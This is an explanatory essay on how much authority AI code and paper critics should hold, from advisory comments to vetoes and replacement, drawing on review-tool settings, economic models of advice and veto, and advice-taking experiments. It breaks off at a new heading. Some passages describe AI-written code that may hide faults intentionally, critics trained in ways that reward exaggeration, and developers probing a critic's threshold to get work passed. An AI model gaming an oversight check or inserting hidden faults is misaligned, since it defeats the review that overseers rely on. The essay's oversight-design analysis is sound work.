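# Advisory or Binding: How Much Authority to Give AI Critics in Oversight

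## What AI critics do and how much authority they can have

An AI critic is an AI model that examines another's work and reports the faults it finds. The work may be code, an answer to a question, a research paper, or the actions of an AI agent (a model that operates software on its own). Engineers and researchers also call these critics reviewers, evaluators or judges. Any team that uses a critic needs a rule for what happens when the critic objects, and that rule sets the critic's authority. It may let the people in charge ignore the objection, or it may require the work to stop.

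### One code change from draft to release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct a delivery address after placing an order. An engineer describes the feature to an AI coding agent, which reads the shop's existing code, writes about a hundred new lines and runs the tests. The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the new lines into the main copy of the code, so nothing has changed for customers yet.

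The pull request triggers the critique. *Code Review*, the manual for a reviewing service from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes several AI agents that read the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A further step tests the suspected faults against how the code behaves and discards the false ones. The service then attaches the remaining findings to the relevant lines and marks each as "Important", as a minor "Nit", or as a fault that was already in the code. In the shop's case, the critic reports one important fault: the new code never checks that the order belongs to the customer making the request, so anyone who guesses an order number can redirect a stranger's parcel.

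In a workflow that Anthropic teaches, the author or a reviewer tags Claude on a review comment, Claude writes the fix, and the discussion thread records the request and the fix. A code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, still has to approve the change before it merges. The shop then releases the new version to its customers, including any faults that everyone missed.

This story has three roles. The developer is the person or AI agent whose work the critic examines, here the coding agent and the engineer directing it. The critic examines the work and reports its findings. The decision-maker, here the code owner, has the final say. Research on advice and on debate between AI models calls the decision-maker the "judge", but engineers often use that word for the critic. One person or model can fill two roles, as when the same model writes and reviews the code. The decision-maker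 can also be a script, such as one that merges every change for which the critic reports no important findings.

The roles also apply to other kinds of work, such as writing scientific papers. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes a system in which AI models draft a paper and AI critics comment on it. A human manuscript owner approves the methods, evidence and claims, can overrule the critics, and releases the paper.

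The choice between advisory and binding critics has become pressing because AI now writes much of the code and people read less of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that an AI critic reads proposed changes before they merge. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) puts Claude's share at roughly 90% for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Many changes get "skims rather than deep reads", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools, in which 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, the software engineer Osmani (2026)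 accepts that people will stop reading every line but holds that a person must still own the decision to ship. That person will depend more on the critic as they read less of the code.

### Seven grades of authority

Review software already offers most of the steps between a remark that nobody has to read and full control over the work. From weakest to strongest:

1. A logged note. The critic writes its finding into a record, and the merge goes ahead whether or not anyone opens it. Gerrit, an open-source review system, has a setting for scores of this kind, which Gerrit's *Review Labels* describes as "purely informational". The shop would find the warning about parcels if somebody went looking, perhaps after the first complaint.
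2. A comment. The finding appears beside the line it concerns, where the developer and the decision-maker can see it before they decide. Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting platform GitHub, works this way by default. Its reviews do not count towards the approvals a change needs, as GitHub explains.
3. A comment that the developer must answer. The change cannot merge until someone has marked every comment as resolved, an option in GitHub's *About protected branches*. Any answer will do. The engineer may repair the address code, or reply that order numbers are too long to guess and close the thread.
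4. A block that the developer can override. The finding stops the merge, and the developer has a stated way past it. On GitHub, a team can have findings above a chosen severity hold up a change until the developer fixes them or dismisses them with a reason, such as "Used in tests".
5. A block that only a third party can override. The engineer now has to convince somebody else, say the shop's security team, that the finding is wrong or does not matter.
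6. A veto without appeal. Nobody may merge the change while the objection stands. The developer can revise the code until the critic passes it, or give up.
7. Replacement. The critic's version takes the place of the developer's. The critic adds the missing ownership check itself, and its code goes into the shop.

Small changes in settings can move a critic from one grade of authority to another. On GitHub, a reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge if the team requires reviews. If that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the block, and that may include the developer. If the team restricts dismissals to named people, only a third party can override the block. Administrators can bypass the rules by default, but another setting removes that privilege. Even then, a block "without appeal" is final only within the review process, because an administrator with the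 right to edit the rules could still switch it off.

Blocks also differ in how hard they are to override. Hospitals have long made this distinction in software that warns doctors about orders. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, separates soft stops, which usually require only that the user acknowledge the alert, from hard stops, which either prevent the doctor from proceeding or require a substantial step first, such as a call to a pharmacist. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet company's in-house critic. According to a third-party summary on sysdesign-wiki, a comment containing "break glass" forces approval whatever the critic's verdict. The company counts how often this happens.

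Replacement also has weaker forms, in which a decision-maker can still reject the corrected draft. Anthropic's review command can optionally apply its findings to the developer's working copy as soon as the review ends, and a button on Copilot's comments lets the developer hand the repair to an agent. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, studies the full form. Under what Ali calls broad override, the critic's recommendation becomes the final decision as long as the software can read it. Under an "evidence gate", the critic may replace a proposal only if it supplies a record showing that the proposal breaks a fixed constraint and that the replacement respects it. A program then checks the record.

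A critic's authority can thus depend on the grounds of its objection. For example, a team might let its critic block security holes but only comment on style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends a stricter arrangement for AI agents that modify themselves, in which fixed mechanical checks have the controlling authority and the AI critic is a "bounded advisor" that cannot approve what those checks reject.

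All seven grades concern objections, but a critic can also have the power to let work through. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced such a power in September. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but this assessment alone does not count towards the approvals a change needs. An administrator can allow Copilot to give approvals that do count, and can limit this to certain files. Where the rules require only one approval and Copilot gives it, a change can merge without any person having looked at it. A critic that can only block may delay sound work, while one that can only approve may let faulty work through.

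### Where advice ends and binding authority begins

A critic's verdict is advisory if the decision-maker may go ahead regardless of it, and binding if it takes effect unless someone uses a stated override. On the scale above, the boundary falls between a comment that the developer must answer and a block that the developer can override. The difference is small, since both hold up the merge until somebody acts. But answering a comment only requires acknowledging it, while overriding a block means deciding against a verdict that would otherwise stand. Gerrit's standard scores follow the same distinction. A reviewer who gives a change -1 would prefer that it not merge as it is but can live with it, and the score does not block the merge. A -2 blocks the change and every later version of it until the reviewer withdraws the score.

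The same critic can be advisory or binding, depending on how a team uses it. Anthropic's service always ends its check with a neutral result, which never stops a merge. But it also publishes a count of its findings by severity in a form that other programs can read, so a team can write a short script to block every change that has an important finding. Two companies could therefore receive identical reviews of identical code, one as advice and the other as a veto. The critic's output alone doesn't show how much authority it has.

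Written rules do not always show how much authority a critic has. Imagine that a code owner receives forty pull requests a day, returns each one that has findings and merges the rest unread. Formally the critic only advises her, but in practice it decides what gets merged. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, write that a person whose job is to confirm what a computer has already determined lends a "veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. They add that oversight requires enough understanding of the system to detect its failures. Whether the code owner would notice the critic's errors is therefore a better test of her judgment than how often she agrees with it, because the critic may be right most of the time.

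A binding verdict can also become advisory in practice. If a developer can lift a block with one click and a stock phrase, and does so every time, the critic's verdict has roughly as much influence as a logged note would.

### Terms for describing critics and the people who use them

Suppose the shop's developers propose 1,000 changes in a quarter, and 50 of them contain a serious fault. The base rate, the share of all items that are faulty before review, is 5%. If the critic flags 40 of the 50 faulty changes, its hit rate, the share of faulty items it flags, is 80%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 sound changes, its false-alarm rate, the share of sound items it flags, is 10%.

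The shop therefore sees 135 flagged changes, of which 40, or about 30%, are faulty. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). If the coding agent improves until only 1% of changes are faulty, and the critic's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the critic flags 8 of the 10 faulty changes and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so only about one flag in thirteen is correct. Those 99 false alarms take some time to read if the flags are comments, but they block 99 sound changes if the flags are vetoes without appeal.

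Uptake is the share of the critic's findings that lead the developer or decision-maker to change something. If the critic posts 20 findings in a week and the engineers change the code in response to 12, uptake is 60%. High uptake does not show that the findings were right, since people can also comply with wrong ones. If the critic has a veto that developers cannot appeal, they must satisfy it to merge their code, so uptake is weak evidence of what they think of its findings.

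The remaining two terms describe people. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. The code owner shows it if she merges the address feature because the critic raised no problems, without opening the file that handles orders. Psychological safety is a shared belief that one can admit errors and raise problems without punishment. A team has it if a junior engineer can tell colleagues that he merged code he did not understand and expect them to help him fix it.

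### Two questions about authority

As Ali points out, the same recommendation can lead to different outcomes depending on whether the critic may advise, reject or replace. Even if everyone behaves the same way, a veto stops a change that would have gone ahead if the critic could only advise. It is harder to predict how the critic and the developers will respond to a change in the critic's authority.

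Giving a critic authority may change what it says. A human reviewer who can stop a colleague's work may become more careful or harsher, or may keep quiet about a doubt that does not seem to justify stopping it. An AI critic could change because its instructions mention the consequences of its verdict, because its training rewards some verdicts over others, or because people configure it differently. Anthropic's service lets a team require evidence before the critic reports certain kinds of fault, or limit its reports in some folders to faults that are severe and nearly certain. A team whose critic can halt a release has good reason to set stricter requirements, but may then lose tentative warnings that it would have welcomed as advice.

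A critic's authority may also affect what developers do with its feedback. They may fix faults they would otherwise have left. They may also give in to mistaken findings because arguing takes longer, learn to write code that the critic tends to pass, or test less because they trust the critic to catch their errors. If a blocked change counts against the developer who proposed it, developers may stop mentioning their doubts in the description the critic reads.

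If the shop turned its critic's comments into blocks and then saw fewer faults reach customers, it could not tell from that count alone whether the critic had become more thorough, the developers had become more careful, or the blocks had stopped more changes. The right remedy depends on the cause. If the power to block makes the critic's reports less candid, the shop could use one critic to advise developers and another to decide on merges. If the reports stay good but developers work around them, splitting the critic may achieve little, and the shop would do better to look at who can override a block and how difficult overriding is.

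## What formal models predict about advice and veto

The simplest way to compare an advisory critic with a binding one is to assume that the shop's critic reports the same findings whether or not it can block, and that the developers write the same code either way. A block then differs from a comment only where developers would have ignored the comment, and we can calculate when those cases justify blocking. Economists have also built models in which an adviser chooses what to report and a proposer chooses what to submit, each anticipating the other.

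### The price of a wrongful block

Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. (The letter b, which stood for the base rate earlier, is the usual symbol for an adviser's bias and has that meaning from here on.) Under advice, developers heed a share uT of the critic's correct flags and a share uF of its false ones. Under a veto without appeal, every flag stops the change. Flags that developers would have heeded anyway have the same effect under both rules, so only the ignored ones count. Blocking costs less than advising when

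p·H·(1 − uT) × (cost of a missed fault) > (1 − p)·F·(1 − uF) × (cost of stopping sound work).

In the shop's quarter, with p = 0.05, H = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the critic flags 40 of the 50 faulty changes and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Suppose developers act on 60% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones when the flags are only comments. They then ignore 16 correct flags and 76 false ones. A veto is worthwhile if 16 missed faults do more harm than 76 wrongful blocks, so one missed fault must do more than 4.75 times as much harm as one wrongful block. If a wrongful block takes up two hours of an engineer's time, a missed fault must do harm equivalent to more than nine and a half hours. A security hole that lets strangers redirect parcels easily meets that threshold, but a confusing variable name does not. The shop therefore has a reason to let its critic block changes for some kinds of fault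 and only comment on others.

The same condition, rearranged, shows where the 4.75 comes from. The required cost ratio is

((1 − p)/p) × (F/H) × ((1 − uF)/(1 − uT)) = 19 × 0.125 × 2.

The first factor is the number of sound changes for each faulty one. If the base rate falls to 1%, this factor rises from 19 to 99 and the required ratio rises from 4.75 to 24.75. The second factor measures the critic's accuracy, and the third measures how well developers distinguish its correct flags from its false ones. If developers acted on both kinds equally often, the third factor would be 1, and a veto would be better than advice once a missed fault was 2.4 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If they acted on 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, the ratio would have to exceed 21.

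Overall uptake does not measure this third factor. In the worked example, developers act on 43 of 135 flags, or 32%. A team that picked 32% of its flags at random would have the same uptake, but a veto would be worthwhile for that team at half the cost ratio needed in the example.

Suppose the shop lets developers override blocks, and that of the flags they would have ignored as comments, they override 57 of the 76 false ones and 4 of the 16 correct ones. Blocking then stops 12 more faulty changes and 19 more sound ones than commenting does. It is worthwhile if a missed fault does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful block, or somewhat more once the time spent on the 61 overrides is counted. This works only if developers think harder before overriding a block than before ignoring a comment.

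### Several critics with a veto each

Some teams run several critics and let any one of them stop a change. If three critics each have the shop's hit and false-alarm rates and err independently, at least one will flag a sound change 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³) and a faulty change 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). Compared with a single critic with a veto, the panel stops about 10 more faulty changes and 162 more sound ones. The two extra critics are worth adding only if a missed fault does more than about 17 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Requiring two of the three to object would do better than a single critic on both counts, catching 89.6% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%.

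These figures assume that critics make unrelated mistakes, but AI critics' mistakes are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two of nine AI critics on a classification task. A standard formula treats k votes with average correlation r as equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, which comes to 2.18 for the nine critics. All nine were wrong together on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten critics were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A team therefore cannot count on getting an independent opinion by buying its second critic from another company.

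In a simple model of how correlation affects a panel, the three critics return one shared verdict on 40% of changes and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.4.

| Rule for stopping a change | Faulty changes stopped, of 50 | Sound changes stopped, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic objects (single critic) | 40.0 | 95 |
| Any of three objects, independent errors | 49.6 | 257 |
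| Any of three objects, correlation 0.4 | 45.8 | 192 |
| Two of three object, independent errors | 44.8 | 27 |
| Two of three object, correlation 0.4 | 42.9 | 54 |

When the critics' errors are correlated, false alarms are less of a problem, because the critics more often raise the same one together. But correlated errors also remove much of the protection that justified the panel, raising the share of faulty changes that all three critics miss from 0.8% to 8.5%. Requiring two objections still beats a single critic in both columns, but by much less than when errors are independent.

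### Why a biased adviser can send only coarse messages

The arithmetic treats H and F as fixed properties of the critic, but an adviser with its own aims may choose its reports for their effect on the listener. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives the standard model of this. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the sender faces no direct penalty for any message and the listener cannot verify it.

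The adviser stands for the critic, and the decision-maker for the code owner. The critic knows how much rework a change needs, which is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The code owner does not know θ. She hears the critic's message and orders an amount of rework a. Her loss is (a − θ)², so large mistakes matter far more than small ones. The critic's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it always wants b more rework than she would want if she knew θ. Both sides know b.

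With b = 0.1, exact reports cannot stay informative. If the code owner took the critic's number at face value, a critic who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the critic would add another 0.1 to compensate, and the numbers would become useless to her. A report limited to two words can stay informative. Suppose "minor" means that θ is below 0.3 and "major" means that it is above. The code owner orders 0.15, the middle of the lower range, when she hears "minor", and 0.65 when she hears "major". A critic who sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two orders, so it does not care which word it uses. A critic who sees 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "minor". The two words keep the critic honest because calling a minor problem "major" would raise the order by 0.5, which is too much to benefit the critic.

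Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that each range in this example must be 4b longer than the one below it. The ranges must all fit between 0 and 1, so their number N is limited to the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models in the adviser's role, lists seven messages at b = 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. From b = 0.25 upwards only one message remains, which is the same as silence. The model always has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone) in which the code owner ignores the critic and the critic reports nothing useful. Economists usually assume that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium, so the figures here show the most that advice can convey in this model.

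### When the adviser decides

The code owner's average loss under advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

At b = 0.1, where N = 2, the code owner's expected loss under advice is 0.031. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figure for this case. If she instead lets the critic choose the amount of rework, it picks θ + b every time and her loss is b², or 0.010, about a third of her loss under advice. At b = 0.3, the critic can tell her nothing, so her loss is 1/12, or 0.083, under advice and 0.090 if the critic decides. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29.

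If the critic only advises, the code owner's orders are right on average but ignore most of what the critic knows. If the critic decides, its orders use all of its knowledge but are always too high by b. When the bias is mild, this excess does less harm than the lost information. A critic that decides also has no reason to exaggerate, since it can order what it wants. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, generalized this comparison to argue for delegation (giving the decision to the informed party) unless the conflict of interest is large.

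The result offers some support for an unusual kind of binding authority, in which the critic chooses the amount of rework. Such a critic has the power to replace the developer's work, the strongest of the seven grades of authority. The argument changes for a critic that can only block, because it has just two outcomes to choose from.

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, model a decision of that kind. An agent sees imperfect evidence on whether a project is good, and gains more than the principal does whenever a good project goes ahead. The agent stands for a lenient critic and the principal for the code owner. Swapping the names of the two outcomes makes the agent a strict critic, biased towards blocking. If the code owner has no information of her own and the critic's bias is small, she follows its recommendation every time, and advice leads to exactly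 the same decisions as delegation. She cannot partly discount a yes, as she could a number, so the critic has no reason to inflate it.

A critic can lean heavily toward acceptance before the code owner stops following its approvals. Suppose the evidence takes the paper's simplest form, the work has a 40% chance of being sound, and the code owner gains as much from a good acceptance as she loses from a bad one. The formulas imply that she follows the critic's approvals until it values a good acceptance six times as much as she does. Beyond that point she ignores the critic and rejects everything, which is still better for her than letting it decide.

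If the code owner has evidence of her own, such as knowledge of the shop's customers, advice becomes strictly better than delegation. She can act on her own evidence when it is strong and use the critic's view when it is not, and a critic with more than two messages can also tell her how sure it is. Garfagnini and colleagues found that advice also beats a rule that gives the lenient critic and the code owner a veto each, so that work goes ahead only if both vote for it. Under that rule, the critic's vote to accept matters only when she also votes to accept. The critic can therefore be less careful and rely on her to stop bad work, which means two vetoes can provide less protection than their separate hit rates suggest.

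### When the critic holds the veto

A critic with a veto also chooses what to tell the developer beforehand. Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, modeled this situation with a president and a legislature in mind. The chooser (here, the critic) holds the veto and knows which outcomes it would accept, but the proposer (the developer) does not. The chooser talks, the proposer makes one proposal, and the chooser either accepts it or vetoes it and leaves things as they were.

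*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2019) places proposals on a scale. Let 0 mean that nothing merges and 1 be the full change the developer wants. The critic's ideal lies somewhere on that scale. If the developer knew it was 0.3, he would propose 0.6, because the critic finds 0.6 as good as 0 and would let it through. A critic with an ideal of 0.3 would therefore rather claim that its ideal was 0.15, since the developer would then propose 0.3. Because the developer knows this, he does not believe exact claims.

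The critic can send at most two effective messages. It can indicate that it would accept the developer's favourite version, or it can threaten a veto, in which case the developer proposes a compromise. The developer still does not know how strict a threatening critic is, so the strictest critics reject the compromise too. *Veto Threats* (1989) notes that the compromise is the only proposal a critic ever vetoes. The developer would learn no more about what will pass from such a critic's detailed critique than from a plain yes or no.

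In this model, the outcome depends on whether the developer knows what the critic will accept, and with an AI critic he can often find out by submitting drafts until one passes. He is then like the developer who knows that v is 0.3 and proposes 0.6. The critic never vetoes, but it is no better off than if nothing had merged. Fewer blocks may therefore mean that developers have found the threshold, not that their work has improved. Kartik and colleagues also show that a proposer who is unsure what will pass usually does better by offering several versions and letting the veto holder pick, which a coding agent could easily do.

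### When the less informed party holds the veto

In most economic models of veto, the better-informed party makes a proposal, and the other party can only accept it or fall back on a default. These models fit two arrangements. In one, the critic proposes a corrected version of the code, and the code owner may refuse it. In the other, the developer proposes a change, and the critic holds the veto but knows less about what the change is for. The second arrangement matters most when the developer is an AI agent that people do not fully trust. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this concern, warning that AI-written code may contain severe faults "whether accidentally or intentionally".

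Dessein found that a principal who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto, even though she need not use it, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, worked out every equilibrium of the game and showed where the harm arises. Suppose the proposer has a bias b of 0.1 and the default is 0.3. When θ is below 0.2 or above 0.6, the proposer asks for θ + 0.1 and the veto holder agrees, because the default would be no closer to what she wants. Between those values, she might reject exact proposals in favor of the default, so the proposer uses only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which reveal θ only roughly. The veto holder's loss is b² + 4b³/3, or 0.0113, compared with 0.0100 without a veto.

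The penalty is small and depends on which equilibrium the two sides reach. Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe another, less informative equilibrium in which the veto holder does exactly as well as under full delegation. Both equilibria are far better for her than advice, at 0.0308.

The default, meaning what happens after a rejection, matters more than whether a veto exists. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov 2004) shows that a veto need not be worse than any other arrangement if the veto holder can choose the default in advance. In the running example, the best default is 1 − b. The proposer then gets θ + b, capped at 1 − b, and the veto holder's loss falls to b² − 4b³/3.

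| Bias b | Messages under advice | Loss: advice | Loss: informed party decides | Loss: veto, middling default | Loss: veto, best default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0113 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0507 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | – | 0.0540 |

(The formula for a middling default does not apply at b = 0.30.)

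In software, a blocked change usually isn't merged, but a team could choose a different default. It might release the change to only a few customers or pass it to a senior engineer.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion to Dessein's. In Marino's model, a veto is better than delegation if it leads the agent to give up low-quality projects and such projects are common enough, however far apart the two parties' preferences are. Here the agent is the developer, and the veto helps by deterring him from submitting low-quality changes. Lubensky and Schmidbauer attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about how often each kind of case occurs. Dessein assumes that all values of θ are equally likely. If the default is close to the right answer in most cases, the veto is better even with Dessein's default.

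That condition resembles the base rate in the cost calculation. A veto is worth more when many of the changes developers would otherwise merge should be rejected. Under Marino's argument, the base rate may also fall once developers expect a block. So a team whose critic blocks almost nothing can't conclude from this alone that the veto is useless.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply their model to a doctor who earns more from heavier treatment and a patient who can refuse it. In AI oversight, the doctor corresponds to a critic that writes repairs, and the patient to a developer who can decline them. The patient is harmed by overtreatment, and also because the doctor misstates the diagnosis to make refusal less likely. This loss of information can do more harm than the overtreatment, so counting only unnecessary repairs would underestimate the harm from such a critic.

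### Whether AI critics behave like these advisers

The strategic models assume an adviser with a stable bias. AI critics do show systematic biases on particular tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, overuse of the label "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the confusions on items that all nine critics got wrong, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of items overall. But a bias on one task is not a general preference for more rework, and a new model version or an edited prompt can change it suddenly. Some experiments have also found AI critics whose response to authority depends on the state of the proposal, and a single bias parameter b cannot describe them.

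The models also assume an adviser that reacts to how people use its advice, and AI critics fit this assumption less well. In the cheap-talk model, exact reports fail because the critic adds to its number whenever the code owner subtracts from it. A critic with fixed weights and a fixed prompt does not do that, unless something in its input tells it how she will respond. If it always overstates the needed rework by 0.1, she can measure the excess on past changes, subtract it, and get a loss of zero, whereas letting the same critic decide would give her a loss of 0.010. If the excess varies around 0.1, subtracting the average removes only part of the loss. For a critic that does not act strategically, the models' conclusion about mild bias therefore reverses, and advice is the better rule as long as the code owner corrects it.

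*Truthful AI Advisors* defends the cheap-talk model by arguing that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit themselves to an externally verified policy. That is true of language models, but the argument overlooks the operator, who can freeze the critic, test it on changes with known faults, and publish its hit and false-alarm rates. Such tests do not prove that the critic will behave the same way on new work or when a verdict has consequences, but they give the code owner evidence of its reliability that no human adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model can offer. The cheap-talk model becomes more plausible if a company trains its critic to increase uptake, because training can then reward exaggeration even if the critic has no intentions.

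Even people, who can act strategically, do so less than the models assume. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) ran a laboratory game in which only a worker knew which of four situations held. The worker and the manager wanted the same project in three of the situations and opposite projects in the fourth. The manager could ask for advice and then decide, or let the worker choose, either freely or from a limited set of projects. The worker corresponds to the critic and the manager to the code owner.

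In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's study, workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when they conflicted. Their advice carried more information than the simplest equilibria predict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of trusting managers may be enough to make honesty worthwhile for strategic workers too. Managers often kept the decision for themselves, and whether they delegated did not clearly depend on how likely a conflict was. Those who did delegate excluded more projects from the worker's choice as conflict became more likely. The equivalent for an AI critic is binding authority over a short list of findings that shrinks as trust in the critic falls.

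The two approaches also make different assumptions about the person who receives the advice. Crawford and Sobel's decision-maker draws every correct inference from every message, so their model can favour binding authority only because the adviser degrades the advice. In the cost calculation, the advice is not degraded, and a veto helps because developers ignore 16 correct warnings. A tired code owner who merges changes without reading them is closer to the developers in the cost calculation, and for her the sizes of uT and uF matter more than the critic's motives.

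## Laboratory experiments on how people take advice

Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on which warnings developers would otherwise ignore, so it matters how people respond to advice they are free to reject. Psychologists have measured this in well over a hundred experiments. Participants mostly guess things like the distance between two cities, which is very different from reviewing code. But many of these questions have known answers, so researchers can compare how much people followed the advice with how much they should have.

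### First estimate, advice, final estimate

The standard design comes from Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. A participant, the "judge" or decision-maker, answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again, keeping or changing her first answer. The second answer is the outcome. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that the design leaves out conversation so that researchers can measure the effect of the advice itself. In many of the experiments, the adviser is absent and a computer shows an estimate that somebody made earlier.

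The usual measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a participant guesses that London and Rome are 1,000 km apart, the adviser says 1,500 km, and she settles on 1,200 km. She has moved 200 of a possible 500 km, so the weight she gave the advice is 40%. Zero would mean she ignored the advice, and 100% would mean she adopted it. When participants choose between options instead of estimating a number, researchers count how often the final answer matches the advice, which is closer to a measure of uptake.

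The formula gives no value when the advice equals the first estimate, so it cannot be used to measure how agreement affects people, such as when a critic finds no fault in code the developer already thought was sound. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which hides any backlash.

### How far people move

In a pooled analysis of 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, people gave advice an average weight of 39%. Two equally accurate people with independent errors would do best to average their estimates, so psychologists generally treat a weight below 50% as discounting. When their accuracy differs, and neither tends to err in one direction, the best weight is the decision-maker's average squared error divided by the sum of hers and the adviser's. If hers is three times as large as the adviser's, she should move 75% of the way toward the adviser's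 estimate.

The table's last column applies this formula in reverse to show how inaccurate the adviser would have to be, compared with the decision-maker, for the average weight in the second column to be the best one.

| What participants heard about the adviser's quality | Average weight | After correction for studies that seem to be missing | Adviser's squared error that would justify the average weight (decision-maker's = 1) |
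|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 29% | 2.1 |
| Neutral or nothing | 37% | 36% | 1.7 |
| High | 48% | 41% | 1.1 |

On average, then, people treated even an adviser with a good reputation as slightly less accurate than themselves. They also treated an adviser with a poor reputation much like one they knew nothing about.

The adviser's reputation predicted how much weight participants gave the advice better than any other factor the researchers could compare. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. The accuracy of the advice may matter too, but only about a third of the results included a usable record of it. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as stock forecasts. If developers behave similarly, they will defer more to a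 critic's opinion on design than to its claim that a line of code will crash, even though the crash claim is easier to check.

An average weight of 39% on advice is not necessarily wasteful. When two people are equally accurate, moving 39% of the way toward the other's answer on every question cuts the average squared error by 48%, compared with 50% for splitting the difference. However, someone who adopts the advice outright on 39% of questions and ignores it on the rest, without knowing which answer is better, gains nothing.

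Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three advice-taking studies, one of them about advice from algorithms, and found three clusters in each: people who declined the advice, people who adopted it and people who compromised. Himmelstein models this as a quick decision about whether to compromise, followed by a more effortful one about how far to move toward the advice. In one of the studies, people discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it.

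Findings about code are often either right or wrong, with nothing in between. The online shop's new code, for example, either checks who owns an order or doesn't. Its developers therefore can't benefit from partly accepting every warning, and must work out which ones are correct.

### Why people discount advice

Psychologists favour two explanations for why people discount advice. One is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. The other is that they overrate their own judgment. A critic that shows the failing input or the unprotected line should reduce the first problem, but that evidence may do little to persuade a developer who believes he is the better programmer. A third explanation, that people stay too close to their first estimate, has had less support in studies that compared all three.

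Information about accuracy does not reliably stop people from discounting advice. Treffenstädt cites experiments in which people still discounted advice after feedback on their own performance. In another experiment he cites, people underused statistical forecasts that were better than their own judgment, even after seeing the outcomes.

Pairs discount advice more than individuals do. In three experiments with 194 individuals and 303 pairs, individuals gave one adviser's estimate average weights of 36%, 29% and 31%, while pairs gave it 23%, 18% and 22%. This is partly justified, because an adviser's opinion deserves half the weight when it is one of two independent opinions and a third when it is one of three. The pairs' weights were close to two thirds of the individuals', which is the ratio of a third to a half.

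But pairs who gained less from having a second person discounted the advice about as much as pairs who gained more. On questions about percentages, individuals were off by 16.2 points on average, pairs who started talking at once by 15.3, and pairs whose members wrote down separate estimates before talking by 14.2. An engineer who has discussed a change at length with a coding agent may likewise feel that two minds have already checked it, but these experiments don't show this because they paired people with people.

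People also sometimes follow advice too much. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describe a game in which participants predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from advisers who performed above, at or below chance. Participants met each adviser several times and still followed the advice more than the advisers' records warranted. The researchers attribute this partly to participants' optimistic expectations at the start. Few people have a confident view about a made-up stock, so the result is consistent with people giving more weight to advice on uncertain questions.

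### What people learn from advice

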